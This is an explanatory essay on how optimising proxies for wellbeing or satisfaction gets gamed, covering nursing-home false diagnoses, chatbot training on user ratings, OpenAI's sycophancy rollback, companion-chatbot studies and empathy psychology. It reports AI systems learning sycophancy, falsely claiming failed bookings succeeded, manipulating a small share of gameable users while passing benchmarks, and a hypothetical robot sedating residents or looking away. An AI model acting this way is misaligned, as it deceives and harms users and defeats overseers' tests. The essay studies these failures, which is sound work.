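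The researchers measured agitation on a scale of 29 behaviours, each scored from 1 to 7 for how often it occurs, so totals range from 29 to 203. After eight weeks, the treated residents scored 7.0 points lower than the control group (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 10.3), an average reduction of 17%. Their pain scores, on a scale from 0 to 10, improved by 1.3 points more than the control group's. When the researchers stopped the treatment, agitation got worse again.

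The agitation score alone could not distinguish this treatment from a sedative, since risperidone had reduced agitation by 18% in its most successful trial, so Husebo and colleagues looked at other evidence. About a quarter of the treated residents took a drug that can sedate, but only three left the trial because of drowsiness or nausea. The treated group also did no worse than the control group on tests of thinking and everyday activities, so sedation is unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

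The effect of expectation is harder to rule out. The trial had no placebo, and although the raters were not supposed to know which units were treating pain, their scores came from interviews with each resident's main caregiver, who could have guessed. Husebo and colleagues admit that full blinding is difficult in a nursing home, and *Treating pain in dementia reduces agitation*, an independent appraisal from the National Elf Service, advises caution for this reason.

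*Does paracetamol improve quality of life, discomfort, pain and neuropsychiatric symptoms* (van Dam, Achterberg and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial in which 95 Dutch residents with advanced dementia took paracetamol for six weeks and a placebo for six weeks, in random order. Their pain, discomfort, behaviour and quality of life were no better on paracetamol than on placebo.

That result is a reason to doubt the Norwegian one, but the trials enrolled different kinds of residents. The Dutch trial took residents with moderate or low quality of life, whether or not they were in pain, and only about a third had clinically relevant pain at the start. In the Norwegian trial, every participant was agitated, 57% had clinically relevant pain, and some received drugs stronger than paracetamol. Both results could be right if painkillers help agitated residents who are in pain and do little for other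 residents.

Habiger, Flo and colleagues (2016) reanalysed the Norwegian data in *The Interactive Relationship between Pain, Psychosis, and Agitation in People with Dementia*. Before treatment, residents in more pain were more irritable and less inhibited. Painkillers reduced neither problem, but they did reduce aggression and restless movement, which had shown no link with pain beforehand. If the painkillers worked only by relieving pain, one would expect the reverse.

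The palliative care doctor Claud Regnard objected to the original trial in a *BMJ* letter, "Pain is not the only cause of distress in dementia". According to Bonifer's summary in *Schmerztherapie bei Demenz*, he argued that painkillers have their own risks, such as constipation from opioids, and should come at the end of the search for causes. The American inspections support his argument. Paracetamol would not have made staff answer call lights, and because it lowers fever, it could have made the man's pneumonia harder to spot. Giving painkillers to every agitated resident is probably better than giving them all antipsychotics, but it still means guessing the cause. Observational pain scales can better inform that guess.

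### Schizophrenia on paper

To discourage misuse, the US regulator CMS began in 2012 to publish the percentage of each home's residents who received an antipsychotic, and in 2015 it added this figure to the star ratings that families use to compare homes. CMS left out residents with schizophrenia, Tourette's syndrome or Huntington's disease because these conditions are recognised reasons to prescribe the drugs. The homes themselves reported both the drug use and the diagnoses.

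If 20 of a home's 100 residents receive antipsychotics, its rate is 20%. If staff then record schizophrenia for 15 of those 20, the measure excludes them, and the rate falls to about 6% (five of the remaining 85 residents) even though no one's medication has changed.

Some homes did this, according to the HHS inspector general's second brief, *Nursing Homes Inappropriately Diagnosed Residents with Schizophrenia* (2026), which uses the same 40 inspections. At one home, the reported rate fell from more than 80% to 5% within a few years as staff systematically added diagnoses. Schizophrenia usually appears by early adulthood and rarely begins in old age. A director of nursing told inspectors that everyone knew the practice was bad but that "schizophrenia will fix the Quality Measures".

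Some homes had software that alerted nurses when a resident on an antipsychotic lacked a schizophrenia diagnosis. Others sent CMS "corrections" that replaced accurate records with false ones. Staff at two homes said company officials had told them to diagnose schizophrenia in residents on antipsychotics who had any of more than 200 other conditions, including epilepsy and coma. Some staff objected, but their director of nursing refused to sign residents' assessments until they added the diagnosis.

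The false diagnosis also weakened other safeguards. A pharmacist has to review each resident's medicines every month and question any drug given without a good reason. A schizophrenia diagnosis gave the pharmacist a reason to accept an antipsychotic, and it could satisfy inspectors too. It could also mislead the people treating the resident. A psychiatric physician assistant concluded that an 85-year-old diagnosed with schizophrenia had more likely had a sudden change in her physical condition, and nobody had run the laboratory tests to check for one.

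Some false diagnoses were mistakes rather than schemes. A director of nursing quoted in *How the DNS Can Lead Risk Mitigation for Schizophrenia Diagnoses*, published by the nurses' association AAPACN, describes an overwhelmed physician who asks a nurse for advice. The nurse, thinking of the home's rating, asks whether the resident might have schizophrenia, and the physician agrees, although neither fully understands the criteria. The rating still improves, so the home has little reason to notice the mistake.

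The extent of the practice is disputed. HHS OIG's *CMS Could Improve the Data It Uses To Monitor Antipsychotic Drugs* compared homes' reports with Medicare claims for 2018 and found that nearly a third of the residents reported as having schizophrenia had no claim for it. McKnight's Long-Term Care News reported that half the homes in an early round of CMS audits admitted misdiagnosing residents, but CMS had chosen homes that it already suspected.

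Brown University School of Public Health's *Brown Study Challenges Common Perceptions of Antipsychotic Use in Nursing Homes* (2024) describes contrary evidence. Theresa Shireman and her team examined residents with dementia in 13,000 homes from 2009 to 2018. Among newly admitted long-stay residents, the share with any of the three excluded diagnoses rose from about 2.2% but never passed 2.9%, according to McKnight's Long-Term Care News (2024). The researchers did not consider this increase clinically significant, and Shireman concluded that homes had not made up diagnoses for residents with dementia.

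Her study is good evidence that false diagnoses were not widespread nationally among new arrivals. It is weaker evidence about diagnoses that homes added later in a resident's stay, and a few homes could record many false diagnoses without changing the national average much. The USC Schaeffer Center summarises a study of military veterans that suggests homes do differ. Veterans who entered the homes with the highest antipsychotic use had about twice the odds of acquiring an excluded diagnosis as those who entered the homes with the lowest.

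In January 2026 CMS changed the measure. As Provider Magazine explains, the old version covered only seven days of a home's own records. The new one adds pharmacy claims for the whole quarter, and it excludes residents for certain diagnoses only if insurance claims support them. CMS expected the national rate to rise from 14.64% to 16.98%. That increase reflects the longer period, the extra data and the stricter rules on diagnoses together, so it doesn't measure how many prescriptions homes had been hiding.

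The new measure has also led to overcounting. WHCA's *CMS Updates Long Stay Antipsychotic Measure Calculation*, a notice from a trade association, reports that CMS had wrongly counted some residents with a history of schizophrenia and planned to correct this on 29 April 2026. The measure also counts any prescription a pharmacy fills, so if a hospital starts a resident on an antipsychotic and the pharmacy fills the order before her nursing home can cancel it, the home's rate goes up even if she never takes the drug there.

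Even a perfect count of prescriptions would be a proxy for misuse, because it would not distinguish the woman who fears murderers from the woman with the unanswered call light. A home can improve its rating by taking either of them off the drug. *Assessing the Impact of the Long-Stay Antipsychotic Measure*, a paper by the consultancy Manatt, argues that homes have stopped the drugs for people who need them. A home could also switch residents to a sedating drug that the measure doesn't count. Advisory Board (2021), summarising an investigation by *The New York Times*, reports that some may have done so.

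### How far the comparison goes

The false diagnoses closely resemble gaming by a trained system. A home that moves a drugged resident into an excluded category gains in the same way as the robot that stops classifying a resident as a person, because the resident is no longer counted. Blocking one way of gaming the measure can also make another more attractive, both to a nursing home and to a robot whose camera is bolted in place.

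The sedation itself is a looser match. The Virginia staff wanted quieter nights and less work, not a reward for making people feel better, and nobody scored them on how distressed their residents looked. Staff elsewhere often knew what the resident wanted, and reading her feelings more accurately would have changed little. They resemble Yoshida and Man's Possessors that could see their Partner's hunger but had no reward for relieving it. A robot rewarded for lower distress scores, by contrast, has a reason to act but a poor reading of how residents feel.

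Inspectors also learned much of this by asking nurses, psychiatrists and administrators, who explained what they had done. Several said that it was wrong. A robot that had merely learned a habit of sedating people could not explain itself this way. Its engineers could, however, log every dose and retrain it under a different reward, which no regulator can do with a nursing home. The habit could also spread faster among robots. Company officials had to hold seminars to teach staff how to add false diagnoses, but a software update could give every robot the same learned policy at once.

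## Chatbots trained on users' expressed mood and satisfaction

Unlike the nursing homes that sedated residents, chatbot companies collect scores for how content people seem and train their systems on some of them. Users can also complain, switch to a rival or ask for a different answer, which many residents could not. Users' expressed satisfaction, meaning what they show or say about their mood or how much they like a reply, should therefore be better evidence of how they are doing. But it is still a proxy, and a chatbot can raise it without helping them.

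Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she has fallen out with her sister over a loan and can't sleep. The most useful reply might ask what they had agreed and suggest ringing the sister in the morning. Whether training favours that reply depends on which signal the company uses.

The simplest signal is a user's rating. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2025) points out that these ratings are free, whereas companies have to pay annotators. A chatbot can earn a thumbs-up by praising the woman's patience or by agreeing that her sister is selfish. Either reply is sycophantic if the chatbot has no good grounds for it.

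Another signal is continued use, which a company can measure by how long the woman stays and whether she returns the next day. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), ChatGPT's router, the component that chooses which model answers a question, learned partly from when users switched models and which responses they preferred. A reply that ends with a question keeps the woman talking, and one that hints that nobody else understands her gives her a reason to come back. If the chatbot helped her make up with her sister, she might not return, so rewarding continued use could penalize the best outcome.

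Some systems use detected mood. RLVER's simulated users supplied an emotion score after every reply, and *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic coach that adapts to people's facial expressions and how long they speak. A funny story might lift the woman's mood within a minute without resolving the quarrel. At two in the morning that may be the kindest thing to do, but doing it every night for a month would help her avoid the problem.

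Only the user generates these signals, so the sister's feelings don't affect them. The chatbot's scope, in the sense used for the nursing-home robot, is one person. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) includes harm to third parties like the sister among the risks of systems that act on people's emotions.

### Training on simulated ratings

Williams and colleagues tested what a chatbot learns from ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its replies. After each batch of conversations, they trained the chatbot towards the best-rated examples and away from the worst-rated ones, then repeated the process with the updated chatbot until the ratings stopped rising.

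They chose four kinds of conversation in which they expected problems.

| Conversation | What the simulated user does | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Expresses a strong wish to do something harmful, such as take drugs again | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | Asks for a booking, but can't see that the booking tool has failed | Claim success, talk the user out of booking, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
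| Action advice | Hesitates over a harmful step, decides, and then rates later replies | Leave out the risks so that the user goes ahead |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

In one therapy conversation, a chef who has given up heroin is anxious about a food critic's visit and considers taking a small dose. The trained chatbot calls this a great idea. In another conversation, a transplant patient asks about skipping a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection, and the chatbot suggests taking a little break. The original model had behaved well in nearly all of these conversations, but such replies appeared within a few rounds of training.

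In the action-advice setting, the chatbot can get higher ratings by changing what users do, not only by flattering them. The simulated users are undecided, and those who take the harmful step enjoy it and may rate the rest of the conversation more highly. A real transplant patient might suffer the consequences long after giving a rating.

The booking setting resembles the earlier example of an assistant that hides installation errors, because a false confirmation pleases the user as much as a real one.

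Many people who talk about their drinking or their temper would rate honest advice above encouragement. Williams and colleagues therefore ran a version of the therapy conversations in which only some users were "gameable", meaning they rewarded harmful replies. The chatbot also received notes on each user's history and character. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to give them harmful advice and behave well with everyone else.

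The researchers illustrated this with two nearly identical conversations in which a man admits to shouting at his staff and his wife. When the notes describe him as independent, the chatbot praises his courage and offers to explore the causes of his anger. When they describe him as gullible, it calls his staff incompetent and says his wife should be more submissive.

A hypothetical example shows why such a small group matters. Suppose the 2% of users who are gameable give 1 point for encouragement and nothing for honest advice, and all other users do the opposite. A chatbot that is honest with everyone averages 0.98 points, and one that encourages everyone averages 0.02. A chatbot that can tell the groups apart and gives each the response it rewards averages 1.00. That is only 0.02 more than the honest chatbot, but training on this reward would still favor the chatbot that treats the groups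 differently. The harm would also be easy to miss, because a reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no gameable user.

The notes made these users fairly easy to identify. In follow-up experiments, the chatbot also learned to identify them from subtle differences in their first messages or from how they responded to its first reply, though some of these cases were slightly harder. But half the users in those experiments were gameable, so the results don't show that it could find a rare group from such subtle cues.

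### Why the repairs only partly worked

Williams and colleagues added standard safety examples to every round of training. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. They did improve the chatbot's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a company relying on those tests would have thought the problem was fixed. The tests detected the harmful behaviour poorly even without the added safety examples. Many of the harmful chatbots scored about the same as the original model, and the one that targeted 2% of users showed no difference from it.

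The researchers also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. They tested giving it a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm. In another version, they used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was best in every setting. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the chatbot still learned to produce harmful replies from the borderline conversations that remained.

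In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to discourage users from booking instead. One user wants a film festival pass but worries about reading subtitles. When the booking tool fails, the chatbot agrees that subtitles can be tiring and suggests trying a shorter film before committing to a weekend. On its own, this looks like reasonable advice, which is presumably why the judge missed such replies.

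The main weakness of the experiment is that its users were simulated. The researchers designed some of them to reward harmful replies, so the experiment can show what this kind of training can do if such people exist, but not how common they are. Real users would eventually discover a false booking, and might then give a worse rating. On the other hand, the training method was fairly weak, because the chatbot found new behaviour only by random variation and usually optimised over one or two exchanges. Williams and colleagues expect stronger methods to produce more effective manipulation, but their attempts at training over as many as ten exchanges were too unstable to test this.

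### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI had a related problem with ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

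OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like a reply. This update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI considers generally useful but acknowledges can favour agreeable replies. The new reward and other changes, including some to the model's memory of users, had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had limited sycophancy.

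A small change in the balance between rewards can be enough to reverse the result. In the simplest case the total is

$$r = w\,q + (1-w)\,u,$$

where $q$ is a score for quality, $u$ is a score for users' approval and $w$ is the weight on quality. Suppose a candid reply scores 8 for quality and 5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. With $w = 0.8$, the candid reply wins by 7.4 to 6.6. With $w = 0.6$, the flattering reply wins by 7.2 to 6.8. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its weights.

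Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because users had responded well, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trial was very unlikely to expose the problem, because it measured the same kind of approval that the new reward had trained the model to get.

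OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it remains the company's best guess because its account doesn't compare versions of the model with and without the new reward. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores to train GPT-5, released in August 2025. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early trials on real conversations, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The real conversations are better evidence, since a model can do well on fixed tests that resemble its training. Both results still depend on how OpenAI identifies sycophancy. The score could become less reliable now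 that it is a training target, as the reward model did in the Echo-N1 experiments when chatbots learned to write longer replies.

In October 2025, after working with more than 170 mental health experts, OpenAI reported improvements in how ChatGPT responds to distress. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reports that the share of acceptable replies in automated tests of emotional reliance on the chatbot rose from 50% to 97%. When outside experts reviewed more than 1,800 replies, GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer problematic answers than GPT-4o, according to The Decoder. That improvement looks smaller than the automated one, though the two comparisons used different baselines.

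OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be 750,000 people among 500 million users. Attached users are not necessarily gameable. They are also a much smaller share than the 2% in Williams and colleagues' experiment, so that experiment doesn't show whether a model would learn to single them out in training.

Progress has not been steady on every measure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes a test that uses long simulated conversations designed to provoke bad replies. The August version of OpenAI's Sol model gave acceptable replies on emotional reliance 96.1% of the time, compared with 98.9% for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, the ChatGPT model it replaced. OpenAI calls the two largely comparable and saw no increase in bad replies during live trials. The document has no section on sycophancy.

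### Agreement that raters overlook

These measurements concern replies that OpenAI or its experts had defined as bad, but which ordinary users may not recognise as bad. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things a supportive reply can do: soothe the user, reframe the situation by suggesting another way to see it, or endorse the user's view of what happened and who was wrong. In a reply to the woman who quarrelled with her sister, "That sounds exhausting" soothes, "Could she have thought it was a gift?" reframes, and "She is using you" endorses.

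Chi and colleagues used 2,991 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. GPT-5.6 Luna answered each post with no special instructions, in the role of a close friend, and in the role of a licensed therapist. Two other language models scored the replies. The table shows how the scores for the friend and therapist replies differed from those for the uninstructed replies, in standard deviations. It also shows the average helpfulness rating that people without clinical training gave to a smaller set of replies.

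| Instruction | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse | Helpfulness, 0–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | — | — | — | 2.73 |
| Friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 | 2.87 |
| Therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 | 2.78 |

Both roles made the replies more soothing, but the friend endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist did the opposite. The 94 American adults who rated the smaller set found the roles about equally helpful. When they looked for each behaviour directly, they noticed, by majority vote, 18 of the 30 endorsements (60%) that two clinically trained annotators had both identified.

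With only 30 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The raters also caught just 67% of reframing, so endorsement may not be much harder to spot than reframing. The annotators agreed only modestly about endorsement, scoring 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.80 for soothing. The test used only endorsements that both annotators had recognised, so the raters might have missed an even larger share of the doubtful ones.

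The similar ratings suggest that people don't penalise endorsement much, but they don't show that people reward it. If a company trained a chatbot on such ratings, the amount of endorsement would depend largely on what else the chatbot was rewarded for. Endorsement can also be correct, since the sister may have behaved badly. Chi and colleagues did not measure how endorsement affects people, and their raters judged replies to strangers' problems.

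Ifländer and colleagues cite work in which sycophantic systems left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to resolve conflicts with others. Such a system would give the woman a more satisfying conversation but prolong her quarrel with her sister.

### Benefits in the short run

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues found that people felt less lonely after talking to an AI companion. Their loneliness fell about as much as it did after talking to another person, and more than after watching YouTube videos. In a separate week-long study, loneliness also fell after conversations with a companion. These experiments are good evidence that companions can reduce loneliness for a while, but they were too short to show the effects of months of use.

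Researchers at Dartmouth College tested Therabot, a chatbot trained on therapeutic dialogues that experts helped write, in a randomised trial with 210 adults. The participants had depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks while the others waited, and symptoms improved more among those who used it. Because participants were assigned at random, access to the chatbot probably caused the difference. Part of the difference may have come from expectation or attention, since those waiting knew they were getting nothing. The result is weak support for training on satisfaction because Therabot learned from expert examples instead of users' ratings.

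It is unclear how long such benefits last. Quan and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 32 randomised trials of AI emotional support that found short-term improvements in depression and anxiety but no significant long-term ones. Most of the trials followed people for no more than eight weeks, so they could easily have missed a lasting benefit or a delayed harm. Quan and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis which found that chatbots reduced symptoms but did not significantly improve overall psychological well-being.

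Quan and colleagues also ran a study in which 19 people used an emotional-support companion for 14 days, for a total of 1,093 sessions. The companion estimated participants' emotions from what they told it, and the researchers compared these estimates with the participants' own reports. People tended to feel better after guided conversations, but the study had no comparison group, so they might have improved anyway.

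Participants felt understood when the companion asked about their circumstances and acknowledged their feelings, which had little to do with how accurate the estimates were. A chatbot rewarded for making people feel understood might therefore get better at asking and acknowledging without getting better at judging how they feel. It could still be useful to someone who mainly wants to talk, but it would be dangerous if it had to recognise an emergency.

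### Longer use and less human contact

In 2025, researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab reported a four-week trial with 981 people. They randomly assigned participants to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice, and to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to spend less time socialising.

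The trial randomly assigned voices and topics, which supports conclusions about their effects. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more. Voice initially seemed to have some advantage over text, but this faded among heavy users. Since everyone used a chatbot, the trial can't show whether people would have been better off without one.

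In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being, even after the researchers adjusted for well-being at the first survey.

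The associations were small. A user one standard deviation above average in intensity of chatbot use was 0.17 standard deviations below average in human contact. A difference of one standard deviation in human contact was associated with a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations in well-being. Less human contact might therefore explain about 0.02 standard deviations (0.17 × 0.14) of the difference in well-being associated with more intense chatbot use.

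Zhang and colleagues call this pathway social displacement, meaning that time with chatbots replaces time with people. Their data fit that explanation, but they measured human contact only in the second survey. The results would look much the same if people who lost a job or a partner during the year had started seeing fewer people, felt worse and turned to a chatbot for company. Initial engagement also had no direct link to later well-being once the researchers accounted for later engagement.

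Dropout adds more uncertainty. Nearly 63% of participants did not complete the second survey, many because they had left the recruitment platform. Heavy users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. The researchers corrected for measured differences, but they can't know whether the people who dropped out had fared differently in ways the study did not measure.

People can feel cared for by a chatbot and still be lonely. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) surveyed 467 users and found that those with closer bonds to their AI companions reported much more care and belonging in that relationship, but closeness was only weakly related to general loneliness. The survey took place at one time, so it can't show causation, but it suggests that a company would learn little about how lonely its users are by asking whether their companion makes them feel close.

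*Loneliness as a Case Study for Social Reward Misalignment*, by Adorno, Moharir and Kandala, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, simulates a person whose loneliness changes over time and for whom repeated short-term comfort causes cumulative harm. It compares an agent rewarded for engagement with one rewarded for the person's long-term well-being. The agent rewarded for engagement learned to give immediate relief without improving the person's underlying state.

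The result depends partly on the harm that the designers built into the model. As an invented example, suppose one evening of comfort lowers loneliness by 2 points that night but adds 0.1 points to each later night. After 20 later nights, the added loneliness equals the initial reduction. If the nightly increase is only 0.01 points, this takes 200 nights, and if there is no increase, it never happens. The simulation can show what follows if repeated comfort is harmful, but finding out whether it is would take long trials with real people.

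### Whether to override satisfaction

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that companies should act without waiting for certainty. They want each company to offer at least one widely available mode optimised for long-term well-being. Users would opt in and choose a role for the chatbot: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. If users consented, the company would ask them days or weeks later whether they regretted a decision or had made progress towards a goal. It could eventually train the chatbot on their answers, which raises the problem of how far to trust people's judgement in hindsight.

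Such follow-ups are slow, and many users would ignore them. Anderson and colleagues therefore also suggest signals that are easier to collect, such as scoring whether each reply helps someone tolerate uncertainty or consider another person's perspective. These would also be proxies, and researchers would have to check whether they predict better lives. The follow-ups could also require companies to collect more private information about people's problems.

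Critics can reply that expressed satisfaction is often good evidence that a chatbot helped. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can see whether it works, and a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update within days, partly in response to user feedback. Comfort also has value in itself, and an adult who says a conversation helped probably knows more about her life than a company does.

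This matters most for people with few alternatives. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support, and had some of them keep diaries. Several had stopped seeing a therapist or could not afford one. Participants valued having something to talk to without feeling judged or burdening their friends. They also described dependency and one-sided validation, and many kept using the chatbots despite knowing the risks. A chatbot that withheld sympathy for their own good would be paternalistic, and might leave them with nobody to talk to.

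Anderson and colleagues accept that paternalism is a real danger. To address it, they say users should choose the mode, see a brief reason whenever the chatbot disagrees with them, and be free to overrule it. They admit that default settings and labels could still steer people. A company might also call its product a well-being mode while continuing to reward engagement, so they want companies to disclose what each mode optimises.

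The charge of paternalism is weaker against changing what a chatbot learns from. Training on approval also interferes with people's choices, since Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to change what users did so that they would rate it more highly. The woman who quarrelled with her sister can ask for sympathy, and usually should get it. But a user who doesn't know that a booking has failed, or that the chatbot has left out a drug's risks, can't ask for the missing information, and a high rating from that user is poor evidence that the chatbot helped.

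## Looking away and narrowing who counts

Some ways of gaming an empathy signal, unlike flattery, need no contact with the sufferer. The nursing-home robot could lower its empathy signal by turning its camera to the wall or by no longer classing the resident as a person, and neither would change her pain or her grimaces. Psychologists have studied the human versions of both for decades. They have studied looking away mostly as part of a debate over whether anyone is ever truly unselfish.

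### Elaine and the electric shocks

In 1981 the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues asked students to watch a fellow student, Elaine, do a task while receiving electric shocks at random intervals. Elaine was working with the researchers, and the students were watching a recording that they believed was live. After the second trial she explained that a childhood trauma had left her unusually sensitive to shocks, and a research assistant suggested that the observer might take her place.

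Batson's team let some students leave if they refused to swap, while others would have to watch eight more trials. The students also read a questionnaire about values and interests, supposedly filled in by Elaine. For half of them, her answers closely matched their own, which was meant to raise their empathy, and for the other half, her answers were very different.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* explains the reasoning. Watching someone suffer is unpleasant. If people help only to end that unpleasantness, they should leave whenever leaving is easy, however much empathy they feel. If empathy makes them want Elaine's pain to stop, leaving won't satisfy them, and they should help whether or not they can escape. The shares of students who agreed to take the shocks were:

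| | Low empathy | High empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy escape | 18% | 91% |
| Difficult escape | 64% | 82% |

The students with low empathy behaved like people who mainly wanted to end their own discomfort. That discomfort depended on watching Elaine, so when they could leave, most did. When refusing meant watching eight more trials, most chose to take the shocks. Among students with high empathy, the ease of escape made almost no difference.

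Each condition had only eleven students, so 18% is two people. But In-Mind's *Altruism* counts more than half a dozen experiments that used the same logic and got similar results, and the Stanford Encyclopedia cites a preregistered online study of 680 people that clearly supported the link between empathy and helping. In one exception, Batson's team told students that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful", and even those who reported a lot of empathy tended to leave if they could.

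A robot rewarded for low observed distress has the same incentives as a student with low empathy, because it loses reward only for distress it sees. Turning the camera away is an easy escape, and bolting the camera in place makes escape difficult. The experiment suggests that bolting it can work, since making escape difficult raised helping from 18% to 64%. But the students had only two options, and the robot can also use the sedative.

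### Why the others stayed

Nobody in this debate disputes that people with little empathy leave when they can. The disagreement is over whether the students with high empathy were also serving themselves in a less obvious way.

One suggestion is that they expected Elaine's suffering to stay on their minds after they left. Leaving would then bring no relief, so they would have a selfish reason to help. Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying how easily participants thought they could put the sufferer out of mind. Empathy was still associated with helping when participants expected to forget easily.

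The psychologist Robert Cialdini proposed another explanation: seeing somebody in need makes people sad, and they help because helping improves their mood. EBSCO's *Altruism, cooperation, and empathy* calls this negative-state relief. If so, people who expect to feel better anyway should help less. Batson's team replied in 1989 with experiments in which some participants expected their mood to improve whether or not they helped. Those with high empathy still helped.

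Cialdini then offered a different account with Brown and other colleagues in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (1997). They argue that empathy comes with a sense of oneness, in which people see part of themselves in the other person, so helping that person is partly helping oneself. In their first study, 90 students imagined that a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a relative had just been evicted. The students chose among seven options, the first of which was not helping. The researchers measured oneness by asking which of seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles best described the relationship, and how far the student would use the word "we" for it. Across three studies, empathic concern no longer predicted willingness to help once the researchers controlled for oneness.

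Batson doubted that people really merge themselves with others. His team identified problems with Cialdini's methods and ran two experiments that avoided them, in which empathy again had a clear effect. Cialdini's side replied in *Does empathy lead to anything more than superficial helping?* that Batson had still not measured all the selfish alternatives together, and that empathy by itself produces superficial helping at best.

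The philosopher Joshua May objects on conceptual grounds. Saving for your own old age is selfish because you benefit. A woman who picks two heavily overlapping circles for herself and her sister doesn't believe that she is her sister, so it is hard to see why helping her sister would be selfish. Cialdini and colleagues say that the merging is conceptual and that nobody confuses the two bodies. That makes their claim more believable, but it weakens the case that the helping is egoistic.

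Cialdini's objection to Batson's method is harder to answer. Batson ruled out one selfish motive at a time, each in a different experiment, but a motive absent in one situation may be present in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls Batson's findings compelling but not conclusive.

These accounts have different implications for machine design. If Batson is right, at least one kind of mind wants the other's suffering to end and gains nothing by leaving. If people help to improve their own mood, anything else that made them feel good would work as well. If people help because they feel oneness with the other person, then Carauleanu and colleagues had the right goal when they tried training a model to process others more like itself. But Cialdini's evidence comes mostly from what students said they would do about an imagined eviction, so it may not apply to neural networks.

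### Five ways to turn sympathy off

Batson's students could escape by leaving the room, and Byrnes describes several ways to escape without leaving. He uses the term Sympathy Reward for the brain's response to how a friend seems to feel, and he hypothesizes that a circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem produces it. Nobody has confirmed that this circuit exists, and *Social drives 1* argues mainly from everyday life rather than measurements.

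The reward responds to thoughts as well as sights. Byrnes explains why with the example of a spider. If the brain punished you only while you could see a big spider, you would soon learn to close your eyes, and feel better with the spider still beside you. He thinks the brain avoids this by letting the punishment itself generalise from seeing a spider to believing that one is near. Sympathy works the same way on his account, so a friend's suffering can hurt even when the friend is far away.

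This closes the easiest exit, but it leaves others. If the displeasure depends on how somebody seems to be doing, then anything that changes how they seem will relieve it. Byrnes lists five ways this can happen. They are easier to compare if the robot's reward formula gains a weight, $w_i$, for how much each person matters:

$$r = -\sum_{i \in S} w_i\,\hat{s}_i.$$

Here $S$ is the set of people one has in mind as people, and $\hat{s}_i$ is how bad person $i$ in that set seems to feel. The formula simplifies his account, and the examples are invented.

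| Route | Effect in the formula | What a tired carer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Not thinking about the person | She drops out of $S$ for now | Take the other corridor |
| Attending to her, but not as a person | She is not in $S$ | Think of "the hip in room 12" |
| Seeing her as an enemy | $w_i$ becomes negative | Decide that she moans out of spite |
| Seeing her as unimportant | $w_i$ shrinks towards zero | Reflect that she is only here for a week |
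| Believing that she is fine | $\hat{s}_i$ is too low | Tell a colleague that she always does that |

Suppose the resident seems to suffer at level 8 and her weight is 1, so thinking about her lowers the carer's score by 8 points. Either of the first two routes reduces this loss to zero, and halving her weight halves it. Turning her into an enemy with a weight of −0.5 raises the score further, because her pain then adds 4 points.

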